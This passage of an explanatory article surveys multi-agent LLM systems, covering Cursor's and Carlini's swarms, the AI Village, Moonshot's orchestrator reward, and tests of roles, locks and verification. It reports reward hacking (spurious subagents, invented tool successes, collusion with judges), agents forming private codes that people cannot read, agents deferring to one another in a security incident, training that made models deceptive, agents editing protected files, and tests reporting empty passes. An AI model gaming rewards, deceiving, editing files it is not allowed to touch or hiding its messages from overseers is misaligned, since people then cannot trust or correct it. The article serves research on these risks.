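Lin points out that the models followed this structure without being trained to, and suggests that it is emergent behaviour. But people found the structure by watching swarms fail and redesigning them, and they also rewrote the instructions between runs. For example, agents told to "generate many tasks" created only a few, while agents asked for 20 to 100 tasks were far more ambitious.

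The model mattered too. GPT-5.2, a general model, planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for programming, so a model that was good at programming was not necessarily good at dividing up the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor credits both smarter models, which stay coherent for longer, and the software that organises them. Cursor changed both at once, so its account does not show how much each contributed.

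### A compiler built without an orchestrator

Carlini used much less structure and still got a substantial result. Sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code written in C into instructions a computer can run. The agents could lock individual tasks, but they had no orchestrator and couldn't message each other. Each agent usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and could build Linux, a large operating system.

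Locks failed at Cursor with about as many agents as Carlini used, and the design of the locks may explain some of the difference in results. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, so the rest had to wait while one held the lock. Carlini's agents locked each task separately, so an agent that found one taken could choose another. The models and projects also differed, so it is hard to say how much the locks mattered.

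Carlini's arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. That was a single task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, and they got no further than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this by redesigning the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled only the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then work in parallel again, on different bugs in different files. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

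This episode is better evidence than the final result because the same agents, using the same model on the same project, failed with one test and made progress with another. Carlini had to make the work divisible because the agents did not find a way to do it themselves, but he did not have to assign each bug to an agent.

Other parts of the record are harder to interpret. Carlini had one agent combine duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist, but does not report how much duplication it found. The agents produced about 1,400 output tokens for every line of the finished compiler. This total includes reasoning, testing and code that the agents later improved, so it doesn't measure waste. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, even though Carlini had added automatic tests to prevent this.

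More capable models also made a difference. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler still could not compile any large real program. Better programming could explain this improvement, even if the agents worked together no better than before.

### The AI Village

The compiler agents could check their progress with tests, but agents with open-ended goals have less to guide them. In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, models from several companies pursue goals such as raising money for charity or setting up online shops. Each agent has its own computer and can use email, shared documents and a group chat. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organisers wanted to see behaviour that standard tests might miss.

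*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the Village, which grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long. The agent's next session starts from that file. If the file leaves out work the agent has already done, the agent may repeat it. The file may also keep a conclusion, such as "that issue has been resolved", but lose the doubts that went with it. Other agents can then accept the conclusion and build on it.

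The agents write many documents to make up for this problem, including handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons. But they rarely go back to them. They don't point new agents to the guides, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. They can now search the Village's history but still make little use of it.

Shared documents are a common form of designed coordination, but here they did little good because nothing made the agents read them. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave texts for their successors. The texts helped preserve knowledge when later agents read and reworked them, but did little when ignored. Similarly, in Paliskara and colleagues' shared food orders, a rule against checking out with unread messages helped much more than the message channel alone.

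Kozobarich stresses that the Village is a field site rather than a controlled experiment. This makes its charity fundraisers hard to compare. According to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised*, the 2026 fundraiser brought in less than the 2025 one, even though the agents used stronger models. They produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, which the organisers found more impressive than the previous year's work. But in 2025 people had prompted and helped the agents in the group chat, which only agents could use by 2026, and a fundraiser run by AI was also less of a novelty by then. The drop in donations is therefore weak evidence about whether the newer models worked together better or worse.

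## Training agents to coordinate

The engineers behind Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler improved their swarms by changing the rules, tests and prompts. Developers can also train a model to decide when to start subagents and what to ask of them. The clearest public account of such training is the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes how the Chinese company Moonshot taught its Kimi K2.5 model to act as an orchestrator.

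### Why rewarding the right answer is not enough

Moonshot used reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely and the others less likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

This gives an orchestrator little reason to learn to divide work. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time when it works alone and would succeed 80% of the time if it delegated well. At first it delegates badly, and those attempts succeed only 30% of the time. If one attempt in eight uses subagents, the average success rate is about 56%. Delegated attempts therefore score well below average, and training makes them rarer before the model can get better at delegating. *Kimi K2.5* calls this serial collapse. The learners in the climbing game got stuck in a similar way. A reward for the answer alone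 also ignores time, since a correct answer gets the same reward after 300 steps as after 30.

A bonus for using subagents would fix the first problem. If every attempt that delegates earned an extra 0.4, clumsy delegation would average 0.7 and beat working alone. But the orchestrator could then collect the bonus by starting subagents that do nothing useful, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism.

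### Moonshot's reward

Moonshot's reward for the orchestrator has three parts:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

Here r_perf measures how well the orchestrator did the whole task, r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which subagents finish their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

The table uses invented numbers, with λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0.2 at the start, and assumes that r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator starts several subagents.

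| Attempt | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward at the start | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three subagents finish useful parts, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Twenty subagents start and two finish, right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Twenty subagents finish trivial jobs, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1 |
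| Three subagents finish useful parts, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The finishing term penalises an orchestrator that starts more subagents than it can use, but it treats trivial subtasks that are easy to finish the same as useful ones. Reducing the weights to zero removes the incentive to create either kind just to earn reward.

At the end of training, however, a right answer earns the same reward whether one agent or several produced it. To keep the orchestrator dividing the work, Moonshot relies on its choice of tasks and on a limit on the length of the critical path. The prompts don't include instructions to work in parallel, but many of the training tasks involve searching numerous independent sources, reading long documents or downloading large numbers of files, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit.

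According to *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator learns whether to use parallel work, with no built-in assumption that it is better. But Moonshot chose training tasks that favour parallel work, so the orchestrator gets less practice at recognising jobs better left to one agent. Teams did badly on such jobs in Kim and colleagues' planning tests.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and their reports count as outside information during training, like search results. Moonshot did this because a subagent can do its part well even when the final answer is wrong, or badly when the answer is right. Keeping the subagents fixed also made training more stable. To save computation, Moonshot began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

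The drawback is that the subagents don't learn to write better reports or to question a bad assignment. People also designed the hierarchy, in which the orchestrator has one tool for creating a subagent and another for assigning it a task, and each subagent returns a single message. The orchestrator decides the number of subagents, their specialities and their tasks. Moonshot's product page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, is therefore only partly right to call the result an organisation "designed by AI, not humans".

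### Measuring the critical path

Moonshot counts critical steps instead of total steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work in parallel. The length of a stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + largest number of steps by any one subagent)

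Suppose a research task needs 60 search steps and one step to write the answer. An orchestrator also needs one step to assign the work. In the last two rows of this invented example, some of the subagents' work is unnecessary or repeated.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 61 | 61 |
| Three subagents with 20 steps each | 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 | 62 |
| Three subagents with 50, 5 and 5 steps | 1 + 50 + 1 = 52 | 62 |
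| Six subagents with 10 steps each, plus 5 each to read the same background | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 | 92 |
| Six subagents with 20 steps each, in three pairs that do identical work | 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 | 122 |

The two teams of three do the same work, but the balanced one finishes in fewer than half as many critical steps. The measure therefore rewards an orchestrator for spreading the work evenly. It doesn't reward adding subagents that don't shorten the longest branch, even though they would increase parallelism gain.

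But it doesn't penalise those extra subagents either. The last team scores the same as the balanced team of three, although it takes almost twice as many total steps. If the duplicates catch an occasional error, they raise the expected task reward without increasing the number of critical steps, so the orchestrator has a reason to keep adding them. A step is also a poor measure of computation, since reading a long document and running a quick search each count as one.

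An efficiency objective could penalize both time and total work. If a team's penalty is its number of critical steps plus 0.2 for every step in the total column, the balanced team of three has a penalty of 22 + 0.2 × 62 = 34.4, and the six agents that read the same background have a penalty of 17 + 0.2 × 92 = 35.4. The smaller team is slightly better. If each total step adds only 0.1, the larger team is better, with a penalty of 26.2 against 28.2. The best team size therefore depends on how much extra work the developer will accept for speed.

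### What the training achieved

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find online. WideSearch tasks require collecting large numbers of facts, and both missing and wrong items lower the score. Moonshot built the third set itself to cover large searches, downloads, reading and writing.

| Tasks | One agent | Swarm |
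|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The gain on BrowseComp depends heavily on how the single agent manages its memory. In the 60.6% run, any task that overflowed the context window counted as a failure. When the agent could discard its history and continue, it reached 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore come from having several context windows. Moonshot doesn't give this comparison for the other two sets, and its own tasks deliberately favour parallel work.

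The swarm was also 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent at reaching a given score on WideSearch, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. Kimi's launch post describes the same saving as a reduction in critical steps that translates into time, so these figures may not be measured running times. The post separately reports that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training. To do that, Moonshot would have to compare the trained orchestrator with the same model before swarm training, giving both the same tools and a prompt that told them to delegate. In the report, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, but both could rise for several reasons. In Gao and colleagues' test, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but didn't save the most time. One would expect this from a model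 that had learned to favour parallel work somewhat too much, though a single test can't establish the cause.

Moonshot has not published the weights λ₁ and λ₂, how quickly they shrink, or how many tokens the swarms used. It also reports no ablations, which would remove one part of the reward at a time to see whether it matters. So outsiders can't tell whether the finishing term prevents spurious parallelism or whether the limit on critical steps would be enough on its own.

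Later Kimi models kept the method. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes the same three-part reward and calls the approach "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". The swarm's limits rose from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. According to a guide from Verdent, a software company, the K2.6 swarm scored 7.9 points higher on BrowseComp than its predecessor, which would put it at 86.3%. The two models have the same architecture, but Moonshot did not disclose what it changed in training, so the gain may come from a better model as much as from better coordination.

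Moonshot still names the method on its page for the K3 swarm, which has the same limits of 300 and 4,000. According to Kimi, the newest model, K3.1 Pro, is a version of K3 with much more training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. If its swarms work better, it will be even harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from learning to coordinate.

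### Other rewards and how agents exploit them

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this kind of training. An orchestration trace records who started each agent, what the agents told each other, which tools they used, and how their results were combined. Zhang sorts the rewards developers can attach to a trace into eight families.

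| Reward | What earns it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | The team's final result | An agent does little and still receives full credit |
| Individual | Each agent's own result | Agents concentrate on subtasks they can easily solve |
| Role-specific | Meeting the standard for a role | The standards for different roles do not match |
| Process | Good intermediate steps | Agents add steps that score well but achieve nothing |
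| Tool use | Successful tool calls | Agents make needless calls or invent successful ones |
| Debate or verifier | A judge's opinion or the outcome of a debate | Agents write too much, or collude with the judge |
| Orchestration | Speed, sensible splits, finished subtasks | Subagents for show |
| Hybrid | A weighted mixture of the others | One part drowns out the rest |

Most of the larger projects use a mixture of rewards, as Moonshot does. An agent learns sooner from more detailed rewards whether it is on the right track, but each added reward is another one it can exploit. In the ten-company task, an agent that earned points for every successful web search could collect them by searching for the same board repeatedly. Some methods prevent this by rewarding a tool call only if it contributes to a good final result. Collusion with a judge is harder to prevent when the judge is a similar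 model, because the two can drift together during training. CriticLean trains its critic against the proof checker Lean, which applies fixed rules that the critic can't influence.

Zhang noticed that methods with many detailed rewards tended to report smaller improvements over their own baselines than methods with few. The methods used different tasks and baselines, so Zhang treats this only as a hypothesis.

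The survey also divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start an agent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. This gap matters because Cursor's early agents stopped too soon and peer agents can keep talking for too long.

### Deciding which agent deserves the credit

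If developers want to train the subagents too, they have to decide how much each one contributed to the team's score. Zhang describes methods that assign credit to whole teams, individual agents, roles, turns in a conversation or single messages.

A method called SHARP uses Shapley values, a standard idea from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the agents could join the team. For example, a researcher alone might score 0.5, a checker alone 0.2, and the two together 0.9. The researcher adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.7 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.6. The checker adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its credit is 0.3, and the two credits add up to the team's 0.9. The computation needed for an exact answer grows quickly with the number of agents, because ten agents can form 1,024 teams, counting the empty one, and each would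 need at least one score.

Other methods use less compute or are more precise. Dr. MAS adjusts the scale of the training signal separately for each agent, because a common scale made training unstable. C3 estimates how the outcome would have differed if an agent had sent a different message. This could identify the subagent that left the departing director out of its summary, which a score for the whole team could not. But of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only two deal with credit for messages, and C3 is the only one that explicitly estimates a message's effect in this way.

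Assigning credit also gets harder as runs get longer, because one final score has to account for more decisions. Academic methods mostly train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports swarms that take thousands. Repeating such long runs takes a lot of compute. If training compares eight attempts at each task, a swarm of 300 subagents could need 2,400 subagent runs to learn from a single task. Training only the orchestrator avoids having to divide credit among subagents, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs.

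### Rewarding a good plan

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the structure of the work much more explicitly. It trains a single small model, rather than a swarm, to use several tools at once, but the model faces a similar problem. It has to find suitable tools in a large collection, work out which calls depend on others, and make the independent calls in parallel.

The model first learned from examples produced by a team of five agents: a planner, a retriever, an executor, a critic and an answerer. Training turned the habits of this hand-designed team into the behaviour of one model. Reinforcement learning then added rewards at three levels:

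- Each step earns a reward for following the required format.
- Each phase earns a reward for its plan. The planned tools must be among those the model has found, the stated dependencies must be right, the order must respect them, and the model must carry out the plan.
- The whole run earns a reward for finding and using the right tools and for the quality of the answer.

Yue and colleagues multiply the plan's reward by the answer's score, so a good plan earns no reward if the answer scores zero. This reduces the incentive to write impressive plans for their own sake. They also put the three rewards on a common scale before adding them. Otherwise, if answer scores typically differed by 0.5 between attempts and format scores by only 0.05, the model would learn almost nothing from the format scores. They still give the answer and tool score the largest weight.

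The trained four-billion-parameter model had the best average success on two sets of tool-use tasks, ahead of systems based on the much larger GPT-4.1. It improved most on tasks that needed several tools. Ablations supported both the two-stage training and the separate scaling of rewards. Yue and colleagues attribute the improvement to better choices of action rather than more steps.

The method depends on knowing how the tools relate to each other. Four language models helped label the relationships among about 50,000 tools, which produced a map with 147,503 links. A plan for building a browser can't be checked this way, because nobody has a map of its parts before the work begins. The rewards also don't directly penalize token use, although a plan with more parallel calls usually needs fewer rounds.

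### Charging for tokens directly

*Kimi K2.5* also describes Toggle, a method that does limit tokens. Moonshot tested it on a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking, rather than on a swarm. Toggle alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the model may use as many tokens as the system allows. In the other, a correct answer earns nothing if it exceeds the problem's token budget, but the budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough.

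Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens and the limit applies once the model succeeds on at least 70% of attempts. If six of eight attempts succeed, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens gets no reward and one of 8,000 gets the full reward. If only four succeed, both answers get the full reward. The model therefore has to learn to solve a problem before it learns to solve it with fewer tokens. Moonshot sets each budget from the lengths of the model's own correct answers at the start of training.

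Toggle reduced output tokens by 25% to 30% on average, with little effect on accuracy. The reduction carried over to science and general knowledge questions even when the model had trained only on mathematics and programming. Moonshot alternates the two kinds of training because models always trained under a strict budget couldn't make good use of extra tokens on harder problems. Moonshot does not report an ablation comparing Toggle with a fixed budget.

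A swarm would need a single token budget for all its agents, or the orchestrator could save its own tokens by handing more work to subagents. The developer would also have to decide which repeated checks to keep. Toggle made the model repeat its checks less often, with little harm on these tests. In a swarm, a second agent's check may be the only one to catch an out-of-date page, and if such errors were rare in training, the reward would train the orchestrator to skip that check.

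### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) that hand-written roles would fade away. Its example was Anthropic's research system, whose prompts specified a "citations" subagent and told the lead agent how many subagents to start. Epoch AI compared such instructions with "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts until better training made it unnecessary. It expected developers to use some of their growing computing power to train models to coordinate, and said it would not be surprised by major announcements within a year or two.

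Moonshot's report appeared a little over five months later and fits the forecast well. The orchestrator chooses how many subagents to start and writes their roles itself. There is less evidence about the large American developers. Zhang found in May 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it trained the models in its coding products to coordinate. OpenAI has since linked a security incident to subagent training, which implies that it trains some models this way.

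Hand-written roles have also become less necessary in some systems that have no published coordination training. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agents a single supervisor prompt with no predefined roles. One team's code for an AMD chip ran 3.01 times as fast as the hand-written version in a widely used program. Another team's control program for simulated two-armed robots scored 62.1, compared with 55.3 for the best entry on the public leaderboard. These were single runs, and the scores don't separate the effect of teamwork from the skill of each agent.

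Epoch AI seems to have been right that rigid roles would become less important, at least for some tasks. It is less clear that training for coordination is the reason, because general model improvements could have the same effect. Some systems also still use rigid roles. Cursor separates planners from workers, and Moonshot's own swarm has a fixed hierarchy.

### Side effects

Training agents to work together can also teach them unwanted habits. OpenAI believes subagent training made its agents defer to one another in a 2026 security incident. If a subagent is rewarded for completing whatever another agent assigns, it has little reason to check whether the assignment is a good idea. Moonshot's frozen subagents can't learn this habit from swarm training, but they may already have it from earlier training.

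Penalizing agents for using tokens could make their messages harder for people to read. An agent can use fewer tokens by dropping explanations and abbreviating, and if the sender and receiver train together, they can develop a private code, as the Hanabi players did. Freezing the subagents also limits this, because the orchestrator has to write instructions that an ordinary copy of the model understands. When a judge scores the messages, they can get longer instead. Zhang reports that agents pad them, and Liao and colleagues' cooperative self-play also produced longer messages. A developer who wants short messages that people can follow would have to reward both brevity and clarity.

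Competitive training carries a different risk, which is that models may learn to deceive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers and voters. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. These models were competing for an audience rather than working in a team, but subagents would be in a similar position if they earned a reward only when the orchestrator chose their answer over the others', since a persuasive report could then earn more reward than an accurate one.

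People may want to step in when they notice such habits during a run, but Zhang found no method that rewarded a team for staying easy to redirect after it started work.

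## Tests of roles, leaders, locks and checks

Most developers who use agents can't retrain the models, but they can impose rules on the agents. The table lists six common kinds of rule and the failure each should prevent.

| Rule | How it works | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | Each agent has a speciality, such as design or testing | Agents repeat some work and leave other work undone |
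| A leader | One agent splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results | Nobody looks after the whole |
| Locks and file ownership | Only one agent at a time can take a task or edit a file | Agents overwrite or repeat each other's work |
| Required reading | An agent can't act until it has read its messages | Agents act on old information |
| A shared plan | One document sets out the goals, priorities and interfaces | The parts don't fit together |
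| Independent verification | Another agent or a program checks work before others use it | Errors spread into later work |

Few tests change only one of these rules at a time. Most compare complete arrangements that differ in several ways, so it is hard to attribute their results to any single rule.

### Roles and leaders

Telling agents to fill particular roles made little difference in Anthropic's game-building swarms. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system of the same name that fits the roles to the task instead. A planning model proposes a team and must justify each role by naming what the team would lose without it. The researchers did not test this requirement separately.

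If one of n agents is the leader and the others talk only to it, the number of pairs that can communicate falls from n(n − 1)/2 to n − 1. For ten agents, that is a drop from 45 pairs to 9, and for 32 agents, from 496 to 31. These are counts of possible links, not messages, and the leader still has to read everything that arrives on its links.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured how token use grows with team size. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Teams of 1 to 32 agents wrote eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. All teams used the same model (a version of Kimi K2), prompts and set of roles. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and Wu and colleagues call this the efficient size.

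That conclusion doesn't follow, because total token use was lowest with one agent and kept rising as teams grew. Suppose one agent needs 100,000 tokens to write a program, while eight agents use 40,000 each. Tokens per agent fall by 60%, but the total rises to 320,000. A larger team could still be worth the extra tokens if it wrote better programs or finished sooner, but Wu and colleagues don't report quality or running time for each team size.

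They also tested a "surgical team", Brooks's idea of a few specialists who work through one coordinator. The team used an older Moonshot model to write five web applications. They compared it with MetaGPT, which also assigns roles, and separately with the coding agent Claude Code.

| System | Required features completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 seconds |
| Surgical team, compared with MetaGPT | 84% | 7,637 | 136 seconds |
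| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 seconds |
| Surgical team, compared with Claude Code | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 seconds |

The surgical team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so its better result may come from writing more rather than from better organisation. The comparison with Claude Code is fairer because the token counts are similar. The team was ahead of Claude Code by 9 and 7.5 percentage points on two applications, but by no more than 2.4 points on the other three. These results are weak evidence of an advantage because they cover only five applications. Wu and colleagues did not vary the size of the surgical team, so they did not test whether a leader limits overhead as a team grows.

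The evidence for a leader is strongest in tasks that require rationing a scarce resource, as with Paliskara and colleagues' token budget, or dividing a broad search, as in Kim and colleagues' financial analysis. Leaders without written priorities made results worse in the hardest merge-queue scenario, and leaders also made results worse in planning tasks with a strict order.

### Changing only the arrangement

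In many experiments, the team has more tools or information than the single agent it is compared with, which may explain why it does better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They kept the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools, the basic prompt and the maximum length of each response the same, and changed only how the agents worked together. Each arrangement forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended.

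They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Arrangement | How it works | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | $0.36 |
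| Independent | Three agents answer separately and a program averages their forecasts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Leader | A planner divides the question among three specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents criticise one another and revise their forecasts | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree, for up to three rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

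Polymarket's prices scored 0.152, so no arrangement beat the market. None of the ten differences between pairs of arrangements was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.075). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that they would need about 500 questions to confirm that consensus is worse than the others, and roughly 1,500 to 2,000 to settle the smaller differences. The costs differed much more clearly, with the leader costing three times as much as three independent agents and showing no sign of better forecasts.

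They also split each score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty of the questions + calibration error − resolution

Calibration error is high if, for example, events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen only half the time. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Debate and consensus had the lowest resolution (0.100 and 0.094, compared with 0.109 to 0.112 for the rest). This fits the prediction that pressure to agree removes useful differences between agents.

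The other predictions were less accurate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expected a leader to reduce calibration error, but the error with a leader was almost the highest. They count three of their five predictions as correct, although their detailed assessment marks two as correct, two as partly correct and one as wrong. The software was supposed to stop at 12,000 tokens per question, but every arrangement averaged more than 15,000, so the limit can't have worked as they describe.

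The study did not include a lone agent for comparison. Web searching was off, so the agents had little to go on beyond a description of each market and its past prices, and there was little work to divide. The more elaborate arrangements used more resources without clearly helping, so the results support averaging a few independent answers for a single judgement like this, but they are a poor guide to large projects.

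### Locks, required reading and shared plans

Locks work best when agents have other work to take up, which Carlini's agents had and most of Cursor's lacked. Giving each file an owner prevents conflicting edits, but it can let agents avoid working together, as some of Anthropic's agents did.

Ownership can also prevent omissions. In one of AutoSwarm's programming tasks, a single agent wrote most of a database's memory manager but left one required component as an empty placeholder. AutoSwarm gave each component a separate owner, and the team tested the components independently before combining them. However, written responsibilities don't block an agent from editing the wrong file. With the model MiniMax-M3, AutoSwarm's teams changed protected files more often than the single agent did. A developer who needs a file to stay unchanged should use software to block edits to it.

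Software can also make agents read, as a checkout block did with good results in Paliskara and colleagues' shared food orders. AutoSwarm's version is more flexible and lets an agent mark a question as needing an answer before a particular decision. Only the work that depends on the answer stops, and a bare acknowledgement doesn't count as a reply. If no answer comes in time, the problem goes to a supervisor.

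Such rules can create a deadlock. Suppose agent A waits for B to choose a file format, while B waits for A's finished file before choosing. Both will wait forever. AutoSwarm therefore checks that the agent receiving a question can answer it without waiting for the sender's work. Li, Li and Huang did not measure how much these message rules contributed, so the food orders are better evidence for required reading.

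A shared plan helps most when it settles something agents would otherwise decide differently, such as how to rank the fixes in Paliskara and colleagues' merge queue. AutoSwarm's plans specify what each agent must deliver, what evidence must come with it, and when the team may use it.

### Verification before anyone uses the work

AutoSwarm divides a project into units of work, and each unit is ready, in progress, in review or done. A unit's result counts as accepted only if

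accepted = it meets the written requirements AND the reviewer approves it

A unit that needs another unit's result can't start until the reviewer accepts that result. If the reviewer rejects the result, it goes back to its owner with comments. A unit that fails or stops early is "done", but its result doesn't count as accepted.

Li, Li and Huang tested AutoSwarm on 117 Minecraft crafting problems. They ran each arrangement once and used GPT-5.6-Luna in almost all of them. They also removed parts of AutoSwarm to see what difference each made.

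| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| AutoSwarm without written requirements | 70.1% |
| Independent agents | 70.1% |
| AutoSwarm without review | 61.5% |
| One Codex agent | 60.7% |
| Codex with its own subagents | 59.0% |
| Leader with messages between members | 52.1% |
| Leader only | 48.7% |
| Group discussion and vote | 39.3% |

Without review, AutoSwarm solved 15 fewer problems and did little better than one agent, even though it kept its roles, supervisors and written requirements. This is some of the most direct evidence that a check can matter more than roles or a leader. Without the written requirements, AutoSwarm solved only five fewer problems, a difference that could easily be chance in a single run.

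Independent agents that exchanged no messages also came within five problems of the full system. Agents working in parallel have more chances to find a solution, so extra computation may explain much of the improvement over one agent. Li, Li and Huang don't report token use or give the single agent an equal budget.

They also found gains in other work. They ran 20 long programming tasks twice with each of three models, and AutoSwarm succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than one agent, or four to six more times in 40 attempts with each model. On 80 investment banking tasks, it met every requirement 41.3% of the time, compared with a published score of 35.3% for GPT-5.6-Luna alone. The two scores come from separate evaluations, so the difference may not be entirely due to teamwork.

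A verifier should run the work as well as read it, as one example shows. An AutoSwarm specialist writing an interpreter for the programming language Scheme made the same mistake as the single agent, which ran on the same model. A test exposed the mistake, the specialist fixed it, and its supervisor confirmed the fix. Another copy of the model might well have approved the faulty code if it had only read it.

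### McEntire's comparison

Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the holiday rental company Wander, found that a single agent failed less often than three kinds of agent team. McEntire gave all four arrangements the same model, a budget of $50 and the same programming task, building the server side of an application from seven separate services. According to CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn’t work* (2026), the failure rate was 0% for the single agent, 36% for a hierarchy, 68% for a swarm that coordinated through shared traces, and 100% for a pipeline.

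Accounts differ on what these percentages count. CIO reports that the single agent succeeded in 28 of 28 attempts. The biotechnology magazine GEN and McEntire's *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* describe 28 programming tasks. But in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire describes one task with a scoring scheme fixed in advance, and refers to 28/28 and 0/28 as scores. So 28 is probably the number of points available, of which the hierarchy scored 18 and the shared-trace swarm 9. If so, each arrangement may have run only once. None of these accounts names the model or gives the number of runs.

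The accounts also disagree about how much the pipeline spent. In the article, McEntire writes that it used its whole $50 budget on planning. In the interview, the figure is $1.90, spent on five planning stages that never led to any code. The pipeline therefore seems to have failed because it never began the work, not because it ran out of money.

The other two teams failed in different ways. The eight agents in the shared-trace swarm coordinated by reading each other's files, and their services had incompatible interfaces wherever the services connected. A shared plan for the interfaces might have prevented this. In the hierarchy, the leader refused to delegate because it judged that separately written parts might not fit together. If it wrote most of the program itself, its run was much like a second single-agent run. The gap between 100% and 64% could then partly reflect variation between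 single-agent runs.

McEntire's pipelines also show how checks can fail. Four code reviews raised 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error, and nine testing stages all reported that "zero out of zero" tests had passed. Since the pipeline in the main comparison wrote no code, these examples presumably come from other pipeline runs.

McEntire argues that better models won't solve the problem, because information gets lost at every handoff. The argument uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. If X is the original specification, Y is the leader's summary of it, and a worker sees only Y before producing Z, then

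information that Z carries about X ≤ information that Y carries about X

The theorem is correct, but it applies only if the worker can't see the specification. A worker that can reread it can recover what the summary left out, but this uses more tokens.

*The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (McEntire, 2026) also reports that coordination overhead rises from 25.5% of tokens with three agents to 69.4% with fifteen, with no variation between models. Measurements of real runs would vary at least slightly, so these figures look like the output of a formula. McEntire's comparison describes failures in useful detail and supports trying one agent first on a project that one agent can finish, but it can't establish how often teams fail.

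### Ten agents repairing a codebase

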